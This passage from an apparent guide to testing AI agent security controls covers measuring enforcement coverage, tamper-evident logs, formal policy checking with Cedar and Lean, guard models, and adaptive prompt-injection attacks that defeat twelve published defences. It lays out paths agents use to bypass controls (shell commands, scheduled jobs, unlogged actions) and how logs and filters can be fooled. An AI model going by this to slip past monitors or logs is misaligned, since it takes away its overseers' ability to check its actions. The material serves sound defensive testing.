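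guardscope compares the two sets of records and assigns each action an outcome. An action counts as checked if it crossed an enforcement point, whether the control allowed or denied it. It counts as bypassed if it crossed no enforcement point and nothing else blocked it. It counts as prevented if a mechanism outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocked it. Actions that guardscope can't place are indeterminate. For a denial, guardscope also confirms that the action left no trace in the kernel record.

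Each tool call carries an identifier that the control must copy into its own record, so guardscope can match calls to records and detect invented identifiers. Actions that bypass the control have no such record, so guardscope identifies them by their target, such as a file name that the workload uses.

### The results

Toyoda and colleagues tested the gateway designs with the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the kernel design with ActPlane. They used Pi as the harness, which can host all eight designs.

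| Design | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | HTTP tool calls only | 0 | All others |
| The same gateway with a firewall | HTTP tool calls only | 2 | All others |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with a firewall | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness permission checks | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Harness permission checks plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
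| Policy engine in the harness process | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 | 0 | 8 |

With harness checks and a gateway together, all seven tool calls went through a policy check, and the other eight actions took effect without one. The gateway didn't increase the number of actions checked, because the harness had already checked every call that reached it. The gateway can still inspect the request in the form sent to the tool server, and it might catch a bad call that the harness wrongly allowed. But it can't act on a file write that never becomes a tool call.

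Toyoda and colleagues conclude more generally that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but no coverage. This is clearly right for five paths that none of those controls checks: direct operations by the harness, local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that outlive their call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. It may be too strong for the paths marked "depends". They say that a gateway can check a call made from inside another tool if the call passes through it, yet they mark the same path as bypassed when the deployment has both a gateway and harness checks. It is hard to see why adding harness checks would stop the gateway from checking these calls.

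The firewall did more than the second check. It prevented both direct network actions, so six actions still bypassed the controls, compared with eight under harness checks plus a gateway. Closing a path also means that nobody has to write a correct rule for it.

ActPlane also checked seven actions and missed eight, but they were mostly different actions. It checked the file, program and credential actions and one of the network actions, and it killed a program that its policy forbade. It missed all seven tool calls because none of its installed hooks covered them. The eighth miss was a message sent over UDP, a network protocol. ActPlane's developers had already documented this gap.

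Harness checks and ActPlane together would therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, all except the UDP message. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers in this way but didn't run that combination. A buyer who tried it might have trouble getting ActPlane to load. It failed on two kernel versions, so the researchers had to keep the test machine on another version that worked.

### How far the results go

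The authors chose the 15 actions, so eight out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often real agents bypass their controls. Nearly all of an ordinary support agent's actions might be tool calls, but an attacker would look for whichever path has no check, however rarely honest work uses it.

Six of the eight actions that bypassed the harness checks took the same path, in which the harness issues operations directly. Toyoda and colleagues define these operations as having no dispatch, the step at which the harness hands over a tool call for execution and can check it. Their example is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, but Claude Code lets operators check tool calls before they run. The measured bypasses are real for the actions in the workload, but a tester has to make an edit and look for a decision in the log to establish whether a particular product's file editor also bypasses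 the checks.

The workload didn't exercise 11 of the paths, so the evidence for those comes only from analyzing the designs. The evidence that the results hold across harnesses is also limited. A second harness, OpenClaw, produced the same counts as Pi, but this was shown only with the simplest gateway. For five of the designs, the counts also matched on two types of processor. These matches are good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but they don't show whether it represents the systems that companies run.

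"Checked" also doesn't mean correctly decided. The runs contained few denials and no attacker, so guardscope addresses only the first of the four questions.

The kernel record omits message contents, includes activity from unrelated programs, and doesn't identify the tool call behind an operation. *AgentSight* (2025) partly addresses this by using eBPF to capture both the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and its system calls. A tester could then connect a program launch with the model's request that preceded it. A sensor on the shop's machine still can't detect whether a remote payment provider sent the money.

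Vendors can make such tests easier by publishing what their controls miss, so that testers can go straight to those gaps. For example, HOL's *Non-coverage contract* states that HOL's product can't detect file edits that the coding agent Codex applies without a tool call.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Buyers may never see a measurement like guardscope's, but they can often see the control's log. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet does this, because a thief has to damage the cabinet to get in. They note that computers seldom work like this, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it.

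A hash chain makes that harder. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in a chain each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent authorization system that calculates each hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and the entry's contents. It uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find different contents that produce the same hash.

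A toy version starts from zero. For each refund, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry number and the amount in dollars, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Recorded action | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $40, allowed | 7 × 0 + 1 + 40 = 41 | 41 |
| 2 | Refund of $90, allowed | 7 × 41 + 2 + 90 = 379 | 79 |
| 3 | Refund of $60, allowed | 7 × 79 + 3 + 60 = 616 | 16 |

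Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to $20. The calculation now gives 309, so the code should be 09, but the log still contains 79. If they correct that code too, entry 3 should end in 26 instead of 16. They have to recalculate every later entry to hide one change. (The toy is easy to fool in other ways, since a refund of $190 would give entry 2 the same code as $90. SHA-256 exists to rule that out.)

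Someone who controls the whole log can do all the recalculation, and the result will pass. They can also delete entry 3, leaving a shorter log that is still consistent. The defence is to give the latest code to an outside party. If that party holds the number 16, a rewritten log ending in 26 won't match. The aiAuthZ design lets operators copy the latest code to external storage that permits additions but no changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept entirely under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

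The shop can also keep such a log without retaining customers' data forever. In aiAuthZ, the codes cover a digest of the sensitive contents, so an operator can erase the contents and still verify the chain.

Now suppose the agent ran a shell command between entries 2 and 3, and the command never reached the control. The control wrote no entry, so the numbers still run 1, 2, 3 and all the codes are correct. Or suppose the refund in entry 2 was really $900 and faulty software recorded $90. The chain preserves the false figure. Giving the final code to an outside party doesn't reveal either problem, because nobody changed the log after it was written.

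*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents and states that completeness is not a goal. The recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that all events reach it. Entries may also go missing without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats whether the log is complete under real load separately from whether anyone can alter it, so a test on a lightly loaded system may not be enough.

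*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Twenty-eight cases are too few to show that an outside log always works, and it would presumably miss actions it could not observe. The hash chain's failure is less surprising, because a hash chain has nothing to compare an omission with.

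One authentic record of a forbidden action, together with a full account of what the agent was allowed to do, can refute the shop's claim that its agent never broke the rules. But to support the claim, the shop needs independent records that would have shown any violation. Auditors who sample entries from a log have the same problem, since they can't sample an action that was never logged.

### A denial and the absence of an effect

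Some tools, such as Microsoft's toolkit, log decisions without verifying outcomes. A tester who finds a logged denial for a $900 refund should therefore check that the payment provider didn't pay it. For a shell command, the tester can check the kernel record to see whether the program launched.

An empty record is evidence that an action did not happen only if the record would have captured it. Before the test, the tester can make a small permitted refund and confirm that it appears in the provider's records, then run a harmless command and confirm that the kernel sensor records it. They also have to wait long enough, because a payment provider may process refunds overnight and a scheduled job may run the next day. The tester should look for the harm as well as the denied request, because an agent that failed to send a customer's address through one tool may have sent it through another.

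### Coverage for the support agent

Suppose the shop puts a gateway in front of its ticket, message and refund tools. The shell tool runs inside the harness, and a firewall blocks connections to unknown addresses. A tester scripts eight actions and collects records from the gateway and from sources the gateway doesn't control. The results here are invented.

| Action | Gateway's log | Independent record | Outcome |
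|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Allowed | Ticket server: read | Checked |
| Refund $40 | Allowed | Payment provider: paid | Checked |
| Refund $900 | Held, then rejected | Payment provider: no payment | Checked, denial confirmed |
| Message a colleague | Allowed | Mail server: sent | Checked |
| Message an outside address | Denied | Mail server: sent | Checked, denial failed |
| Run a shell command | No entry | Kernel: program started | Bypassed |
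| Write a file from that command | No entry | Kernel: file written | Bypassed |
| Connect from that command to an unknown address | No entry | Firewall: refused | Prevented |

Five of the eight attempted actions reached the gateway, so coverage is 62.5%. Of the six actions that took effect, the gateway checked four, or 67%. Someone with only the gateway's log would see five actions and five decisions and might report 100% coverage. A coverage figure therefore has to state its denominator, which must come from a source other than the control.

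The failed denial doesn't lower coverage, because the message did reach the gateway. The shop may have left its message rules in log-only mode. Coverage can't reveal that fault, so the table has a column for the independent record.

An overall percentage can also hide the path that an attacker would choose. If the tester added 992 ordinary ticket reads, coverage would rise to 99.7% (997 of 1,000 actions), but the shell command would still run unchecked. The shop should report results for each path and require that no action bypasses the gateway on any path that can move money, expose customer data or run code.

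Both bypasses come from the shell tool. Since the policy denies every use of the shell, the shop could remove the tool and repeat the eight actions to confirm that no other tool can start a program. If the shop instead moved the tool behind the gateway, the gateway would receive and check only the request to run a command, not the file operations that followed.

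## Checking that the policy forbids what its owner means to forbid

A call that reaches the gateway still goes through if the policy allows it. Suppose the shop's owner has two requirements for the support agent, written in ordinary English: it may send messages only to colleagues, and no large sum may leave without a person knowing. A developer turns them into two rules, shown here in simplified Cedar:

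```
permit send_message   when recipient like "*example.com"
permit issue_refund   when amount <= 100
```

The star matches any characters, so the message rule accepts every address at the shop's domain, example.com, and also every address at badexample.com, which belongs to someone else. The refund rule lets the agent issue twenty refunds of $100, or $2,000 in total, without a person seeing any of them.

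### Where the meaning gets lost

The message rule mistranslates a clear requirement, so a tester can find the address fault by comparing the rule with the requirement. The refund rule accurately translates "refunds up to $100 need no approval", but that sentence was already a poor statement of what the owner wanted. The same comparison won't reveal the refund fault until somebody writes down a requirement about totals.

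The same rules can also mean different things in different engines. Microsoft's toolkit allows any action that matches no rule unless the operator changes the default, so two "permit" rules on their own would restrict nothing there. Precedence varies too. In Cedar, any "forbid" rule that applies overrides every "permit" rule, whereas in a firewall that uses the first matching rule, the result depends on the order of the rules.

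Mistakes in names cause less obvious failures. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a rule about an entity type called "Uzer". The name is well formed, so Cedar can't detect from the rule alone that the author meant "User", and the rule never matches anything. As with a rule that produces an error, the mistake is more dangerous in a "forbid" rule, where users are also less likely to notice it.

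Cedar includes a validator for such mistakes. The developer supplies a schema that lists the application's entity types, their attributes and the actions that apply to them (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). The validator checks each rule against every combination the schema allows, and warns if a rule would always be true or always false. It would catch a refund rule that refers to "total" when the tool's field is named "amount", but it would miss both of the shop's faults, because both rules are well formed and both sometimes apply.

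A rule may also lack information that the requirement depends on. The owner said "colleagues", but the engine receives only a string, and a mailing list at example.com might forward everything to an outside contractor. The policy language may also be unable to express the requirement. The support agent's original policy covered "every recipient", but the grammar that Cutler and colleagues give can test whether a list contains particular items, not whether each item fits a pattern. The rule above therefore assumes a tool that takes one recipient per message.

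### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A tester can use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to search for a call that the rules allow but the requirement forbids. The solver takes a formula about numbers, strings and other data, and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

For the message rule, let $r$ be the recipient. The rule and the requirement become two conditions:

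- $A(r)$: the string $r$ ends in "example.com".
- $R(r)$: the string $r$ ends in "@example.com".

The tester asks the solver for any $r$ that satisfies

$$A(r) \land \lnot R(r).$$

One answer is an address at badexample.com. The solver might instead return the bare string "example.com", which isn't an address. The tester would then add the condition that $r$ is a valid address and repeat the query. Once the solver returns a realistic counterexample, the developer changes the pattern to "*@example.com" and runs the query again. The solver now reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that no string of any length gets past the rule and breaks the requirement, which testing a thousand sample addresses could not do.

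We should also check the reverse, whether the requirement permits an address that the rule blocks. Here the answer is again no, but only because $R$ leaves out colleagues at uk.example.com. If the shop has any, the repaired rule now blocks their addresses, and the solver can't detect this.

Cedar's designers built the language with this kind of query in mind. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the analysis compares two sets of policies by turning each set into a formula. A solver then searches for a request, together with data about users and resources, that one set allows and the other doesn't. If the solver finds one, the developer gets a concrete case to examine. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do-list application, the case involves a named intern who could see which lists he owned before a rule change but not after it. Encoding and solving their example questions took 75.1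 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run on every edit.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source command-line tool for comparing policy sets. It classifies a new set as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each set allows something the other denies. The shop could write its requirement as one policy set and the developer's rules as another. For messages, the tool should report that the original rules are more permissive than the requirement.

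AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing application, where one rule lets people view and comment on their own photos and on anyone's public images. A developer splits it into three rules: permit owners, permit image files, and forbid access to private files. The tool reports that the new policy is less permissive, even though it looks the same. The "forbid" rule now locks owners out of their own private photos, a mistake that tests would have missed if they only tried to break in. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the rule for image files, the tool reports that the new policy is equivalent to the original.

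The tool can also check a single policy set for rules that have no effect, conditions that can never hold, and actions that the set always denies. AWS uses similar checks in AgentCore, where a language model drafts Cedar rules from plain English. According to AWS, the service checks each draft against the tool's schema and looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks are useful, but they don't compare the draft with the English sentence. A rule that also accepts badexample.com could well pass, because it is neither impossible to satisfy nor wide open, so someone still has to state the requirement separately.

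### Twenty refunds

The refund rule shows how a correct analysis can miss the point. If the tester asks for a single refund that the rule allows and that exceeds $100, the solver has to satisfy $a \le 100$ and $a > 100$ together, and correctly reports that it can't. The owner cares about the total, so the formula needs at least two refunds:

$$a_1 \le 100, \qquad a_2 \le 100, \qquad a_1 + a_2 > 100.$$

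This has many solutions, such as a $100 refund and a $1 refund. Twenty refunds can total $2,000, and the total has no maximum because the policy doesn't limit the number of refunds.

To fix the rule, the developer adds a value $t$, the amount already refunded to the customer without approval, and allows a refund of $a$ only if $t + a \le 100$. The tester then checks whether an allowed refund can take the total above $100. It can't, because the new total is $t + a$, which the rule limits to 100. Since $t$ starts at zero, the total stays within the limit however many refunds the agent issues.

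That argument depends on $t$ being right, and several things could make it wrong. It's unclear from the requirement whether the total covers a ticket, a customer or a month, and an attacker who can open several accounts will benefit from the narrowest reading. If the gateway checks two refunds at the same time, it may read $t = 0$ for both and let both through. If the shop's software counts a negative refund that the payment provider then rejects, $t$ falls even though no money came back, leaving room for a larger refund next time.

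### LeanGuard and rules about earlier events

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that handles history more systematically. It uses policies written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A rule can require that something happened earlier, that it was the previous relevant event, or that a condition has held ever since. For the shop, a rule could require the agent to read an order before refunding it. LeanGuard also records an approved call before the tool runs, so a second call can't evade the policy while the first is still pending.

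It allows a call only under this condition:

$$\text{some permit holds} \;\land\; \text{all requirements hold} \;\land\; \text{no forbid holds} \;\land\; \text{no rule fails to evaluate}.$$

Unlike Cedar, LeanGuard doesn't ignore a rule that produces an error. It also takes its facts from the application's database and a log of earlier events, so the words "the customer has already confirmed" in a ticket don't count as a confirmation.

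The researchers tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under written policies. They formalized the parts of those policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, which took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 tool calls from five Qwen models, and the researchers sorted these calls into five classes. A call can belong to more than one class, and 72 of the stops were software faults.

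| Class of violating call | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | Unknown tool or malformed argument | 551 |
| State incompatibility | Cancelling a flight that has departed | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Authorization failure | Changing another customer's order, or acting without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
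| Policy prohibition | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket, even with the customer's approval | 313 |

A list of allowed tools would block many of the invalid invocations, nearly all of which were phone-company agents calling tools on the customer's device. It would do little about the other four classes, in which the agent calls a legitimate tool in the wrong circumstances.

Without a guard, at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy ran and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With LeanGuard, none did. As Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, this result is guaranteed, because the same policy determines which calls run and which count as violations. The guard's effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it only refused bad calls, and 70.9% when it also told them which rule had failed and suggested what to do. The drop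 from 72.7% to 70.9% was not statistically significant overall, but in the retail tasks, which are the closest to the support agent's work, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

On DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the policy let agents read records and not change them, which blocked legitimate work as well as attacks. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks are better evidence because they rarely require changes. There, legitimate success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A support agent couldn't operate under this read-only policy because it has to issue refunds and send messages. In DTap's customer-service tasks, only 29.0% of legitimate work succeeded.

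In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, which a policy on tool calls doesn't govern. For example, some replies gave a false bill amount or asked for passport details under a pretext.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. The search found a provably acceptable change for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a bad argument value. Most of these changes redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search ran afterwards on recorded calls, so we don't know whether agents would have used the corrections well.

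### What a proof covers

LeanGuard's main theorem is that any call the system allows satisfies the formal policy. To conclude that the agent can't break the policy, we also have to assume that the facts supplied to the checker are true and that every call that matters passes through it. guardscope's measurements are a reason to test the second assumption before relying on it.

The theorem also doesn't cover the translation from English into Lean. The largest of the five models judged the behaviour of all five, including its own, against the original written policies, and still flagged 88 episodes under LeanGuard with feedback. When Sankar and colleagues audited these episodes, they found some errors by the judge, but also requirements that nobody had put into Lean and customer confirmations that a model had recorded wrongly. None of these problems would invalidate a proof about the Lean rules.

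The tools may also behave differently from the model. The repaired message rule accepts any string that ends in "@example.com". If the message tool splits a string at commas and sends to each address it finds, the rule will still allow a call that lists an outside address first. Similarly, the refund rule compares a number with 100, but the refund tool may read that number as dollars, pounds or cents. A tester should try values near each limit in a test copy of the tools and see what happens.

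The engine that applies the rules may differ from the one in the proof. Cutler and colleagues proved properties of a version of Cedar written in Lean, but companies run a version written in Rust. The researchers compare the two on large numbers of random inputs, which gives strong evidence, but not proof, that the versions agree.

No solver can determine whether $100 is a sensible limit. The owner of a shop that sells $8 phone cases might want a much lower one.

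### Restricting what the agent can do

A policy can be tighter for a particular task than for the agent as a whole. Shi and colleagues' Progent works this way. According to Sankar and colleagues, it expresses least-privilege policies, which grant only the access a task needs, as symbolic constraints on tool calls. For ticket 4312, the constraints might allow the agent to read the ticket and refund the order it concerns, up to the order's price. The engine would refuse a refund on any other order, even if text in the ticket had led the model to request one.

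Like any rule-based check, this protection works only if the call reaches the engine and the constraints are right. Constraints on arguments can also miss violations that depend on the order of events. Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench and counted episodes in which a call that broke LeanGuard's policy took effect. This happened in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% with no guard, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 41 violating calls that ran under Progent, 23 broke a rule about the order of events, for example by acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. Judging violations by LeanGuard's own rules favours LeanGuard. The benchmark also has no attacker, so it barely tests Progent's main purpose or its resistance to attackers who adapt to it.

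CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps an agent's trusted control flow (the sequence of steps) separate from untrusted data and uses capabilities to limit where data may go. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to refund the order in ticket 4312 if the parcel never arrived. The employee's request sets the steps, which are to read the ticket, find the order, check the delivery, and issue the refund. Text in the ticket can supply the order number but can't add a step that runs a shell command. A capability attached to a customer's home address could prevent the agent from sending it outside the company.

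Such a design could give a much stronger guarantee than a guard model because it doesn't depend on recognizing malicious text. The guarantee covers which steps run and where data goes, not whether the data is true. A customer who lies about a double charge can still get a refund if the steps rely on the customer's word. The guarantee also requires the employee's request to be trustworthy, so it doesn't hold in a deployment where the user is the attacker.

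How much legitimate work a restriction blocks depends on how much of the task the request specifies in advance. "Deal with ticket 4312" specifies very little, since the right action depends on the ticket's contents. The owner could have the agent check with the employee again after reading the ticket, or limit the agent to a few fixed procedures such as refund, replace and escalate. Both options are safer than letting the ticket determine the next step, but both leave more tickets for people to finish. In LeanGuard's read-only trial, most legitimate tasks failed, which shows how much work can be lost when the restrictions don't fit it.

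### Policies that a model has to read

Some requirements can't be checked against any field in the request. For example, the owner might want the agent to refuse refunds to customers who seem to be abusing the returns policy. A guard model can read a rule like this in English and judge each call against it.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated applications to train and test such a guard. It fills in a rule template, such as a maximum amount per transfer, with one of the application's tools. An attacking model then writes a request that should lead to a violation, and an agent without access to the policy proposes a tool call. The framework runs the call and records the result. A language model and an executable rule checker judge whether the call broke the policy, and people review the test cases. Every violation uses a tool that the policy permits, so a list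 of forbidden tools would catch none of them.

The attacker controls the request but not the policy or the data the guard sees. The results below are first for scenarios similar to those used in training, then for scenarios from unfamiliar groups.

| Arrangement | Attacks that got through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
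| Untrained guard model | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Guard after ten rounds of training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard reduced successful attacks by 44% in familiar scenarios and 40% in unfamiliar ones, compared with the agent that had the policy in its prompt. About one attack in seven succeeded against that agent, and about one in twelve against the guard. The guard also refused fewer legitimate requests than the agent did, although training had made it stricter than the untrained version.

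These results are weaker evidence about judgement than they seem, because the researchers wrote code that checks the ten types of rule, which include amount limits, time windows, restricted tables and a requirement for two approvals. Shang and colleagues say that a company with complete checks of this kind can use them directly, but they don't compare the guard with such checks. For a $100 limit, one line of Cedar is better than a guard that misses 8% of violations. The guard is useful when nobody has written the code or when the information isn't in a form that code can check.

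Each violation also shows up in a single call, so the benchmark contains nothing like the twenty refunds. The "unfamiliar" scenarios still come from the same simulator and the same ten types of rule. On VIOLA, a separate collection of recorded multi-agent runs, the trained guard wrongly blocked at least one call in two-thirds of the compliant runs. That figure is imprecise because there were only 18 compliant runs, with many calls in each, but it suggests that the owner should test such a guard on the shop's own rules before relying on it.

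Long policies are a further difficulty. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to read a policy of one to 100 rules and list those that an agent's recorded behaviour broke. On their own test set, the largest model correctly classified 89.5% of cases as compliant or violating. This accuracy hardly fell with length, at 88.4% for policies of 51 to 100 rules. However, the model missed 17.8% of the violations. It named exactly the right set of broken rules, or correctly found none, in 77.1% of cases.

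AdaGuard did worse on DynaBench, a test set that other researchers made. Its accuracy there was 76.8%, while an older specialized guard of similar size reached 80.1%. AdaGuard's scores measure how well it reviews an agent's work afterward, because the record it judges can include what the tools returned. A guard that must decide whether to stop a refund before it happens has less information.

A simple way to test whether a guard follows written policies is to keep the agent's behaviour the same and change only the rule, such as its threshold or an exception. Feng and colleagues do this in part of AdaGuard's training data. The shop could test its guard on a $150 refund under a $100 limit and again under a $200 limit. If the verdict doesn't change, the guard is probably applying a general pattern of suspicious refunds instead of the written limit.

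### Generating tests from the written requirement

People tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the rules. Microsoft's open-source tool ASSERT, released on June 2, 2026, generates test cases from the written requirement instead. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the process. A language model expands the requirement into a list of permissible and impermissible behaviours, which people can edit. ASSERT then generates conversations that vary in ways the developer specifies, such as the type of customer or the tools available. It runs them on the real agent, records every tool call, and has a language model judge each record against the list.

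Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, published on August 24, tests a demonstration bank agent against the requirement that reading or changing a sensitive customer's data needs verified authorization. The deposit-account service called a check for this that was correct and had passed its tests, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services that developers added later did not. Because the requirement wasn't limited to a particular service, ASSERT generated test cases for all of them and exposed the gap.

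Microsoft then compared fixes on the same 72 prompts. The rate of forbidden behaviour was 8% originally, 6% with a stricter prompt, and 0% with a rule that covered every service. Since 8% of 72 is about six prompts, the drop to zero is based on few cases. These prompts also wouldn't reveal a gap in how the rule handles missing data. In the excerpt that Microsoft prints, a record without a risk level counts as "standard", so the rule would not apply to a new service whose record left out that field, much as the old rule did not apply to the loan service.

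The bank agent's other problem was pressure from people who claimed authority they hadn't proved. No field distinguished these requests from honest ones, so Microsoft tried a classifier. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a stricter prompt both eliminated the forbidden behaviour. The original agent already mishandled 27% of the legitimate cases. The classifier left that rate unchanged, while the stricter prompt raised it to 47%.

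Microsoft reports that ASSERT's model judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80–90% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with each other in about 90%. ASSERT could therefore miss a few violations even when it reports a violation rate of 0%. Microsoft also warns that vague requirements produce vague tests. Given the requirement "no large sum may leave without a person knowing", ASSERT might test only large refunds and omit twenty small ones that add up to a large sum. The owner should look for missing cases like this while the list of behaviours is still easy to edit.

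### Breaking the rules on purpose

However the shop gets its tests, it needs to know whether they would fail if the policy contained a mistake. Software engineers check this with mutation testing. They make a small, deliberate change to a program, producing a "mutant", and run the existing tests on it. If every test still passes, the tests don't detect that change.

The repaired policy allows messages only to addresses that end in "@example.com", limits each customer's total refunds without approval to $100, denies the shell, and denies everything else by default. Suppose the shop has five tests. To pass them, the policy must allow a message to a colleague and a first refund of $40, deny a message to an unrelated domain and a shell command, and hold a refund of $900 for approval.

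| Deliberate change | Do the five tests notice? | Test that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "@" from the address pattern | No | Message to an address at badexample.com |
| Raise the refund limit to $1,000 | Yes | The existing $900 refund |
| Check each refund alone, ignoring the total | No | Two refunds of $60 to one customer |
| Require less than $100 instead of at most $100 | No | A first refund of exactly $100 |
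| Allow unmatched actions by default | Yes | The existing message to an outside domain |
| Delete the rule that denies the shell | No | None |

The last change has no effect because the default still blocks the shell. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. The tests detected two of the five remaining changes, or 40%. The three they missed include both of the original faults, so the developer's first policy would have passed this test suite.

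Deciding by hand whether an unnoticed mutant is equivalent to the original policy can take a long time. For rules written in Cedar, the comparison tool can check this. If the two are equivalent, the tester discards the mutant. If they differ, the solver can produce a request for which they give different decisions, and that request becomes a new test once the owner confirms which decision is right.

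The shop should run each new test through the real gateway and tools as well as the policy engine. Sending the two $60 refunds through the full system also checks that the running total updates between them. A high mutation score applies only to the rules already in the policy. The original policy had no limit on total refunds, so no mutant could have removed one.

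## Testing controls against attackers who adapt to them

The repaired policy limits what the support agent can send, refund and run, but it doesn't detect instructions aimed at the agent in a ticket. Suppose the shop adds a guard model to detect them, and the vendor reports that it blocked 495 of 500 known malicious texts (the numbers are invented). An attacker whose first ticket fails will reword it, file it again and see whether a refund arrives. The vendor's 99% block rate covers only the 500 known texts, which this attacker has no reason to use.

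### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Developers usually know the attacks in a public collection. They may train a guard model on them or adjust its threshold until it blocks them. A high score then shows little except that this tuning worked. The collection also becomes outdated, because it contains texts that fooled earlier models.

Much of the published evidence on agents comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. It has 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as sending an email to a stranger. AgentDojo plants the attacker's text in something the agent reads, and code checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The attack texts included in the benchmark are fixed templates.

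*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these templates with an attack that keeps revising its text. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the revised attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A vendor could therefore add a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini, run the standard template, and truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

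### The attack loop

An adaptive attack is designed for, or adjusted to, a particular defence. The attacker usually writes a text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result, revises the most promising attempts, and repeats. In an attack on the support agent, the guard might flag the first ticket, the second might get past the guard but not persuade the agent to act, and the third might produce a refund request that a reviewer rejects. An attacker who can tell these failures apart knows what to change next.

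The strength of such a test depends partly on what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internal values, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. Knowing how the defence works can also help the attacker. MELON, one of the defences they tested, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Their attack succeeded against one model 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had information about how MELON worked.

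Attackers need feedback to improve from one attempt to the next. If they learn only that an attempt failed, their search is close to random guessing, so Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each failure from 1 to 10. The number of attempts, the computing budget and the skill of any human attackers also affect the result. Without these details, "we tested adaptive attacks" could describe one person working for an afternoon or an automated search running for several weeks.

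### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose 12 published defences of four types. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model to get forbidden content.

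| Type | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats trusted instructions, or adds a protective prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Adds a classifier that flags malicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
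| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel: above 80%; MELON: 95% |

The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The figures in the table come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The Data Sentinel figure is also slightly different because it measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task instead of its own.

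The researchers used three kinds of automated attack. In the first, a language model had five tries at each target in each of 32 sessions, and training reinforced whatever had worked. The second was a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the defended system. The third calculates changes to the text from a model's internal values. The researchers used it against only one defence, and they consider such methods unreliable for language models.

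The search attack on AgentDojo allows a more direct comparison because every row uses the same attack and the same 80 scenarios. All figures except those in the last column are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never succeeded, with or without a defence.

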